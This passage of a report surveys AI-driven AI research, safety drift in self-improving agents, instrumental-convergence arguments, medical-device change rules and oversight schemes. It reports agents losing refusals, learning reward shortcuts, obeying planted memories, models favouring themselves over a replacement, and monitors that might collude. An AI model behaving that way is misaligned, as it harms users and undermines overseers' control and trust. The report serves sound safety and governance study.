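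Much as the outside tests suggest, Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at picking important problems, judging which findings are reliable and recognising when to abandon an approach.

OpenAI's published account has less detail. In July 2026, it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who add that the release's 81-page technical document does not mention this contribution. The saving was in labour, and an agent could achieve it by carrying out a plan that people had written. OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

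Google DeepMind was more cautious at first. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That percentage counts a one-line correction the same as a new design, so it measures how often people were involved but not how much they decided. The other 12% could be mostly routine maintenance.

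In late November, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He was using the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors, and people could still choose every goal for such AI. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless most of the gains he meant came later.

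### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main exception. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

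The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

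Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and its stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. It also said that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way.

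In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company was less definite and called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

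METR measured how quickly models improve and estimated how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Neither number measures who decides what to work on, since a company could double its pace while people chose every research question, or slow down after letting agents choose.

### How much progress depends on choosing well

Sceptics mainly argue that the impressive results come from problems with an automatic score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, argues that benchmarks of this kind have encouraged speculation about imminent recursive self-improvement while leaving out much of what research involves. An agent can raise a score by trial and error, but it can't learn that way which hypotheses deserve attention or what evidence would settle a question. On this view, an agent that trains models ten times faster is still a tool,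 because people choose what to train.

Anthropic argues that great insights matter less than people suppose. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work Claude is good at. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions and left the rest to AI, each could steer far more research. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear.

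The disagreement depends on how much of AI development consists of raising known scores, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic seems to be right that weak research judgment does not prevent acceleration, since METR found substantial acceleration while models still failed open-ended tests. Extrapolating to research without people also requires assuming that agents will learn to set directions or that progress can continue without anyone setting them well. Lim and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because one human instruction helped their agent more than hours of its own further work. As agents take over more of the execution, a poor choice of direction will also waste more of their work.

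Research judgment may be trainable. Developers usually improve models by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is hard to define or slow to appear. Lim and colleagues suggest copying a run at the point of decision, letting one copy continue and the other switch, and rewarding whichever choice leads to the higher score. This works for decisions whose results appear within hours, but the value of a research question may take years to become clear and can depend on what other people later do with the answer. Kirgis and colleagues consider using AI reviewers to provide the reward, since the reviewers correctly rejected the agents' two weak papers. The study included no good papers by the agents, so it cannot show whether those reviewers would recognise one.

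## How self-chosen changes can drift from the designers' aims

A change can make a system better at its task while damaging something that nobody measures. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested the safety of systems that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow.

### Four routes to less careful behaviour

Absolute Zero changes the model by training it on problems the model sets itself. SE-Agent, a coding agent, changes its memory by distilling strategies from its past software repairs, which it reads before new work. AFlow changes the workflow by searching for a better sequence of calls to a model. All three went through the same safety test, which contains 160 requests to write malicious software that a safe system should refuse.

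| What changed | System | Score on its own kind of task | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero (7B coding model) | 19.9% → 31.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% |

A drop in refusals can overstate the rise in harmful output. SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 points, but the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. These coding systems also changed most on malicious code. On a broader set of harmful requests, the rate of safe answers from four Absolute Zero models fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. After training on tasks chosen from its own failures, a separate agent that operates a computer completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%.

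In the tool experiments, an agent first received a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could write and save a tool for it. It then received a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive whose file paths might overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of jobs, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool had a security flaw, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. Shao and colleagues did not run the same agents without saved tools, so the result shows that agents write insecure tools but not that saving tools makes agents less safe.

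Agents were even less careful with other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time.

### A score that leaves out safety

These results have at least three explanations, which call for different remedies. The simplest is that the score did not reward caution, so the search did not select for it. Harmless training data was enough to erode caution. Absolute Zero's self-made training problems contained nothing harmful, yet when Shao and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model on only the correctly solved ones, its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%. Under Absolute Zero's own method, it fell less, to 63.5%.

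AFlow left the model unchanged, but its winning workflow asked the model for three answers and then had it choose one. Before the change, the model refused 36.3% of the malicious requests. If the three answers were independent and the choosing step always picked a real answer over a refusal, the refusal rate would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. Three answers to one request are surely not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how refusals can almost disappear even though the model is as likely as before to refuse in any single answer. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave its best coding agent a similar way of generating several answers and choosing one.

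If this explanation is right, the natural remedy is to make safety part of the rule for adopting changes. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before any change goes live, but the fixes they tried were applied after the changes. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Instructing AFlow's selection step to avoid harmful answers lowered the success rate of malicious requests only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

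### Experience that teaches a shortcut

A system may also drift because it learns something false or one-sided from its own record. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This resembles objective hacking, except that the agent learns the trick from its memory while in use.

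Shao and colleagues also wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models they tested behaved unsafely without the memories. In one run with them, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one medical case, where the memories showed that reassurance pleased patients, Gemini advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The test shows that models will follow misleading memories, but since people wrote them, it doesn't show how often an agent would produce such memories itself.

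Accurate memories of harmless work can also make agents less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models gather experience only from benign tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three of their safety tests. With GPT-4o, for example, the agent carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks before gathering experience and 50% after. In a version where the agent kept adding to its memory, the figure reached 51%, but it was only 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories rather than the longer prompt.

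Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned unsafe and found that most of the memories described how to complete a task but not when to stop. A minority of cases, up to 39% for one model on household tasks, reflected greater competence more than weaker caution. In these, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent finish a harmful task that formatting errors had blocked.

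In the same study, agents behaved more safely when the memory also held examples of refusals, though they began to refuse harmless requests as well. Drift therefore depends on what the experience contains, and having a memory does not make it inevitable. Shao and colleagues partly reversed the drift in SE-Agent by telling it that its memories were "for reference only". Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its performance on a sample of 50 software repairs did not drop.

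### Tools that carry flaws

An agent can cause harm without becoming less cautious if it reuses something flawed. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard. Much later, someone asks the agent for the standard scripts, and it installs the one that leaks the files.

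Researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, which are written procedures an agent can reuse. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a later session that contained only harmless requests. An attacker had written half of the tasks the agents learned from, and all four agents ran on one model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary use would have this effect.

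Checking skills worked better than most remedies for drifting models and memories. One system inspected each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent reused it, which cut harm in the later session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Removing unsafe steps sometimes removed useful ones too, and a gentler version kept more of the benefit but gave slightly less protection. Blocking a harmful action at the last moment is a weaker defence because, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes, it usually leaves in place the memory or workflow that led to the action.

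### How much harm the changes add

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEABench* that Shao and colleagues compared average scores before and after changes, which does not show that a particular change caused a particular failure. They instead ran pairs of personal-assistant agents on the same tasks, with only one agent in each pair able to change itself. In their main result, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none.

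That contrast comes mostly from selection, because the researchers searched for tests on which the unchanged agent was safe. Across all 3,435 attempts the search generated, the changed agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). In 242 cases, only the unchanged agent failed. The difference of 8 percentage points is a fairer estimate, but it probably still overstates the difference in everyday use, because the search kept revising tasks to expose failures in the changed agent.

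Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to memory or instructions, but only 55% after changes to tools. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request. An agent using such a tool can leak the details even when its reasoning is harmless.

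### The argument that drift has a direction

In these experiments, the score and the agent's experience determined how its behaviour changed. An older argument holds that advanced systems will tend to change in the same direction whatever their goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain tendencies, such as a drive towards self-improvement, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed things that would help a system achieve most goals, including survival, keeping its present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

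Applied to a system that proposes its own changes, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has a goal and prefers the changes that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. More resources, better memory and continued operation would help with most goals in most situations.
3. When something would help with its goal, the system will usually find it worth pursuing, even after counting the costs and whatever else it values.
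4. The system can recognise this and is able to propose such changes.

Systems with very different goals will therefore make similar proposals. More storage, a longer memory and protection from being switched off would all help the expense agent file claims, even though none of them is part of its goal.

Premise 2 is plausible, and much of the dispute is about premise 3. Bostrom moves directly from saying that these things are useful to saying that agents will likely pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, yet he doesn't try to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth what he would have to give up in trying. A machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk quickly would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

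Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument leaves open how much power an agent will pursue. An expense agent that asks for a larger storage quota and one that seizes the company's servers both want resources, but only the second is dangerous. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that agents will pursue power even if this disempowers humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every rival because they also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

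### What Turner's theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). As Thorstad sets it out, their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that always follows the best possible course. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) per step. They define the power of a state *s* as

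*power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]*

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. Power in this sense means how well the agent could do from that point on, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

The main theorem compares two moves, one of which opens up a copy of everything the other makes possible, and perhaps more. If no third move leads to either set of states, then for "most" rewards the move with more options is at least as likely to be the best one. "Most" is defined by taking any set of rewards, reassigning them to the states in every possible way, and counting how many assignments favour each move.

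Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle into job A or job B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A patient agent will shut down only if shutting down has the reward of 3, which is true in two of the six assignments, and will stay on in the other four. With nine jobs instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one assignment in ten.

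The proof is sound, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the agent acts perfectly, and its model leaves out training, so every reassignment of rewards counts equally. Thorstad objects that a person who would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her did not acquire those values by chance. Training similarly favours some values over others. Later theorems build on the same model, including one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about trained agents.

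Thorstad also shows that the theorem's result depends heavily on how one counts states. If a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever replaces the single "off" state, the theorem favours entering that network. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

Turner and colleagues prove a theorem about keeping options open, but they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also prove that moving towards more power is not always more likely to be optimal, because it can be a detour.

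### Gallow's random desires

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He gives each complete way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others and with the same expected size. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping its present desires.

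Suppose an agent can take prize A now or wait and choose from four others. It will wait unless A is its favourite of the five, so it waits about 80% of the time. This bias towards further choices resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. The same bias favours playing Russian roulette if surviving a round leads to further choices and the safe option ends the game.

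He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better thinking. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, since it cannot foresee what its improved self will choose. His result therefore does not support the prediction that proposals will favour better memory.

One reply is that random desires over complete histories of the world are a poor model of any system people would build. The expense agent presumably cares whether claims are right and is nearly indifferent to everything else, including how it gets them right. For such an agent, acquiring extra resources has few downsides in itself, so premise 3 looks stronger. Gallow anticipates part of this reply and thinks it begs the question to assume that an agent does not mind the means, because it might prefer not to take time away from its task. Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the claim that the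 argument works for any goal, because the reply relies on what designers are likely to build. Gallow concludes that researchers need to study which desires AI systems will actually have.

Critics have also attacked goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow partly supports. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue anything it still wants. Gallow reaches a different answer because his agent looks ahead and judges the change by its present desires.

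Thorstad relies partly on language models' grasp of morality, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up cancer research. In the misevolution experiments, however, Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience can weaken GPT-4o's refusals, so such restraint is less durable than his example suggests. The results do not confirm Omohundro's prediction either, because the agents mostly drifted towards doing whatever the user asked and did not try to gain resources or avoid being switched off.

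### What systems have actually proposed

Some proposals by self-improving systems seem to fit the argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine's retries use more computing power, its summaries let it keep working for longer, and hyperagents gave themselves persistent memory. MedRSI's tool for measuring the optic cup fits less well, since it is useful for diagnosing eye disease and little else.

These lists hardly support the argument, because the tasks rewarded such features. An agent that loses track of a long repair will score better with a summary, and a human engineer who wanted only a higher score would have added one too. Such features also appear in language models' training data. If a system would propose a memory whether or not the argument is true, the proposal is not evidence for the argument.

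The lack of alarming proposals is equally weak evidence against the argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine could propose only improvements in coding, and MedRSI could propose only diagnostic tools. Neither had a permitted way to propose a larger budget or protection from shutdown, so premise 4 did not hold.

A better test would give one system many goals, including some for which memory and extra running time are useless, and let it propose changes to its budget and lifespan as well as its tools. The argument would gain support if the system kept proposing more resources for itself under most of the goals, including when the designers' benchmark did not reward the increase.

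The nearest evidence comes from choices models state in tests, not from capabilities they propose for themselves. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether a better-performing candidate should replace a deployed model. When assigned the role of the deployed model, they tended to favour themselves if the candidate's advantage was small, though some gave way as it grew. As the candidate, most favoured replacement as soon as they had any advantage. They could have learned this double standard from human writing or from the role itself, without working out that survival would serve a goal.

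## Rules that expect changes to be planned in advance

People can limit this kind of drift by deciding, before a system is used, which changes it may undergo. Some laws already rely on this approach. In the United States and the European Union, a company that sells diagnostic AI can improve it without a new review if the company described the improvement beforehand. Both sets of rules depend on the designers having a roadmap they can show to a reviewer, so the rules are poorly suited to a system that works out its own next capability.

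### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies may sell them. A company normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for companies that retrain their software every few months. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve future changes together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

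The company describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as the current *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance does not bind anyone, but it shows what the agency is likely to accept. A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. It also states whether a person or the software itself will install the change, and whether every device will get the same one.
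2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks that the company fixes in advance, which are an adoption rule in all but name.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from new camera models, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. A plan may include changes that software installs automatically, though the FDA suggests that the company set boundaries for these.

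A company will probably need a new submission for a significant change that is missing from the plan, or for a listed change that it cannot carry out as the protocol describes. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too. If the company departs from an approved plan, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order against the company.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples describes something close to an unplanned capability. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs become unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the company notices the model can now also predict instability before it begins. The company must file a new submission to add this ability to the device's approved uses, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

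The same example includes a safeguard against slow decline. The retrained model may detect slightly fewer cases of instability, within a fixed margin, but the company has to compare it with the original device, not the latest version. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the detection rate falls by 1.5 points with each of five successive versions. Every version would pass a comparison with its predecessor, although the fifth would be 7.5 points worse than the original. If each were compared with the original, the second version would already fail, because it would be 3 points worse.

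### The European rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that device law requires an outside body to assess. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including those for accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight.

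*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains how Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. A change qualifies if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment.

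Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation, according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits retraining on data from new patients better than adding a tool with its own function.

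None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, diagnostic software in Europe remains under the EU's medical device law, with its own guidance on which software changes are significant.

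The delay gives regulators time to clarify the definition, which companies find hard to apply. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu by a working group of early adopters, calls the definition vague. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish criteria and examples. He lists external tools, additions to an agent's scaffold and revised prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks. These are the changes that self-improving agents most often make.

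### A measuring tool that nobody listed

Suppose a company sells an agent that helps eye clinics detect glaucoma from photographs, loosely modelled on MedRSI. Its approved plan lists two changes, retraining on new photographs and accepting more models of camera. A year later, the agent groups its missed diagnoses, infers that it cannot measure the optic cup, and proposes a tool that does. The two regimes would probably treat the steps that follow like this:

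| What happens | FDA | EU AI Act, once its duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the agent as planned, and it passes | No new submission | No new assessment |
| The agent builds the tool and tests it on stored photographs | No new submission | No new assessment |
| The agent uses the tool when it diagnoses patients | Probably a new submission | Probably a new assessment |
| The agent also reports its measurements to doctors, as a new approved use | New submission | Probably a new assessment |

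In the third case, under the FDA's guidance, the company returns to the ordinary question of whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It would almost certainly have to answer yes, because it built the tool to change diagnoses.

European law leaves a little more room for argument. The company could argue that the agent has the same purpose and still meets every requirement, only by a wider margin. Under Article 3(23), a change has to *affect* compliance, whereas Recital 128 includes any change that *may* affect it. A tool that raises average accuracy could still do worse with certain cameras or groups of patients, as one of MedRSI's rejected tools did, so a cautious company would assume that it needs a new assessment. The EU's general guidance on product rules lets a company reuse its earlier tests for anything the change did not affect, and the FDA likewise concentrates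 on the parts that changed most.

Both regimes regulate the adoption of changes and mostly don't restrict proposing or building them. In Europe, though, the AI Act's exemption for research and development does not cover tests in real-world conditions. MedRSI's trials used stored images. If a clinic tried the tool on incoming patients, the company might have to follow a separate procedure that requires a registered testing plan and the patients' consent.

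Controlling which changes are adopted can still influence which ones a system proposes. To avoid new submissions, the company could instruct the agent to suggest only changes on its list. The agent would then keep retraining itself but still miss the same diagnoses.

It is also unclear who would be responsible if one clinic's copy of the agent installed the tool by itself. Under the AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a clinic that deliberately added the tool, even if nobody else used the modified version, but here nobody at the clinic decided to add it. Schnurr identifies a similar gap for general-purpose agents that end up doing high-risk work nobody chose to use them for.

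A change can also affect systems other than the one that makes it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set the sensitivity of alarms on the ward. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. It also changes which patients the first program rates as high-risk, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed them. The update follows its plan, and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

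### Approving a procedure instead of a list

A plan written before sale cannot name a tool that the agent will propose two years later, but it could describe how the company will test any tool the agent proposes. The regulator could approve that procedure.

Existing plans already partly accommodate systems that propose their own changes. The modification protocol is a procedure, and the FDA is willing to consider automatic changes within stated boundaries. Schnurr points out that providers in Europe can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broader one will cover more later changes. Requiring a separate submission for each of MedRSI's 16 tools would also have made patients wait for every improvement.

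The main objection is that a regulator cannot judge the safety of a change that nobody has described. The FDA has to reach a finding on each change in a plan, and its guidance ties each change to a particular test. Its 2024 draft guidance on plans for all devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, warns against listing "any/all modifications that a manufacturer may possibly make". A procedure that covered every possible tool would be just as broad, even without a list.

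The right test also depends on the tool. A company can check a tool that outlines the optic cup by comparing its outlines with a specialist's. To check one that predicts which patients will lose their sight, it may have to follow them for years. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of ventilator software makes a change listed in its plan but has to judge the result against a different reference standard from the one it had named, which is enough to put the change outside the plan.

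An open-ended procedure would also let some useless tools through by luck, as MedRSI's adoption rule may have done. If each useless tool has a 5% chance of passing and the agent tries 40 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In its guidance, the FDA also asks companies how they will prevent bias when they reuse test data.

A narrower plan might meet most of these objections. It could cover only tools that measure structures visible in the photographs the agent already receives. It could also require the company to check each tool against specialists' outlines, using data from patients it has not used before, and allow up to four new tools a year. Such a plan would include the cup measurement and probably the rim measurement that MedRSI built later. It would exclude the network that MedRSI trained to combine three kinds of examination. The FDA might still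 refuse, but a company could make a reasonable case based on the agency's remarks on boundaries. The agent would choose the items on its roadmap within a category that people had defined.

A regulator would still have to watch for many small changes that add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. He says these reviews would let regulators leave individual routine updates alone, but warns that they would add to companies' costs. His paper had support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient treatment of routine updates, though the reviews would apply to them too.

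Reversing a change also needs planning. The FDA asks in its guidance whether a company has criteria for restoring an earlier version. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends considering recoverability before adopting any lasting change, and notes that removing an unsafe component may leave behind skills or workflows derived from it. In the eye clinic, withdrawing a faulty cup measurement would mean finding every later tool that used its output.

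### Where routine development ends

Device regulators can compare a changed system with the one they approved. General-purpose AI usually has no such baseline because, as Schnurr notes, no conformity assessment has defined its intended purpose. Proposals for governing self-improvement in general AI therefore need a different trigger for review.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, has begun a project to identify when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, with an initial grant of $875,000. When it announced the project, IST said there were no agreed signals for this. Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, asks in the post *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

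The word "configurations" matters because the same model can be an ordinary programming aid when an engineer asks it for code, and part of a self-improving system when a program feeds its failures back to it every night. Testing the model alone would not distinguish these uses. The Institute for Security and Technology says its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* will develop thresholds, monitoring and escalation procedures for systems that can modify their own behaviour. Such thresholds would apply to a system's ability to propose and build changes, before it had adopted any of them.

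A Chinese proposal from July 2026 draws its lines more explicitly. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, divides systems into five tiers:

| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed target | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, with compulsory outside tests |
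| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully recursively | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The eye clinic's agent would belong in the third tier, because it infers what it lacks and adds to its own tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place, because it worked towards a fixed benchmark score, as in the second tier, but did so by proposing changes to its own code.

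The article also proposes four "gates" to regulate every step from proposing a change to adopting it. The first limits a system's permission to modify itself and do original research, and the second limits its access to key resources. The third keeps any one system from controlling the whole cycle of proposing, building and evaluating changes, and the fourth requires human approval for all major changes. The article criticises plans from OpenAI and Anthropic because they start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe and don't divide up the cycle in this way.

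All such thresholds depend on what counts as the system. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. In the expense example, it could be the foundation model, the agent with its tools, or the whole office, including the accountants who send claims back. The model never changes, the agent changes every month, and the office would have been improving its procedures anyway. A threshold that does not specify which of these it applies to could include almost any organisation that uses AI, or exclude nearly every self-improving agent built so far.

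### Checking every action

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, instead assume that companies will let AI do research on AI, and try to control what it does during that research. The research model works in a sandbox and can act only through a gateway, which is ordinary software that permits operations people have approved in advance. The gateway records every action, keeps a copy of the record outside the company, and prevents the model from proposing one action and running another.

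Before a project starts, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. People must approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training process or tests. Creating or promoting a successor model always needs human approval.

Two other models monitor the work. One comes from the same company as the research model and checks every action, since only a model of similar ability could keep up. It may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so a second monitor from a different company must approve all non-routine actions and check samples of the rest. The second monitor reports to an independent panel, which reports to a government body. Either monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on the independent panel can restart it.

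This scheme is similar to a change control plan that approves a procedure, except that it classifies actions instead of product changes. It lets the research model propose anything but regulates building, testing and adoption, with the strictest checks on changes that would affect later models. This emphasis is sensible because a mistake in a training process or an evaluation can distort every later decision. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly, and the tiers could miss harm caused by many routine steps combined.

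Ginns and colleagues tested their design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour researchers had seen in real experiments. The design would have stopped three of them before they took effect. The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but they were judging their own work, and no company has reported using the design. They acknowledge that using a competitor's model as a monitor would require the company's consent or a law.

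*From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a simpler system, a group of software-writing agents that improves its written rules, with a recorded author, reason and human approver for every change. The human effort this required did not fall by itself over time. Some of the system's automatic gates also failed without warning, usually because the input contained more than one item, stray spaces, or line endings from a different operating system. These failures suggest that a gateway that checks everything a research model does would need thorough testing, preferably by someone who had not written it.

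Others doubt that governments should build anything so elaborate yet. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that the public now relies mostly on faith in the leading companies, but opposes compulsory standards for now because its author doubts that policymakers could design them. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also wants to avoid a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. It makes 23 recommendations, starting with public information about how far companies have automated their research, and legal requirements to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Disclosure would leave companies to propose, build and adopt new capabilities themselves, but it would give regulators some of the facts they need to set a threshold.

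### Banning systems for what they can do

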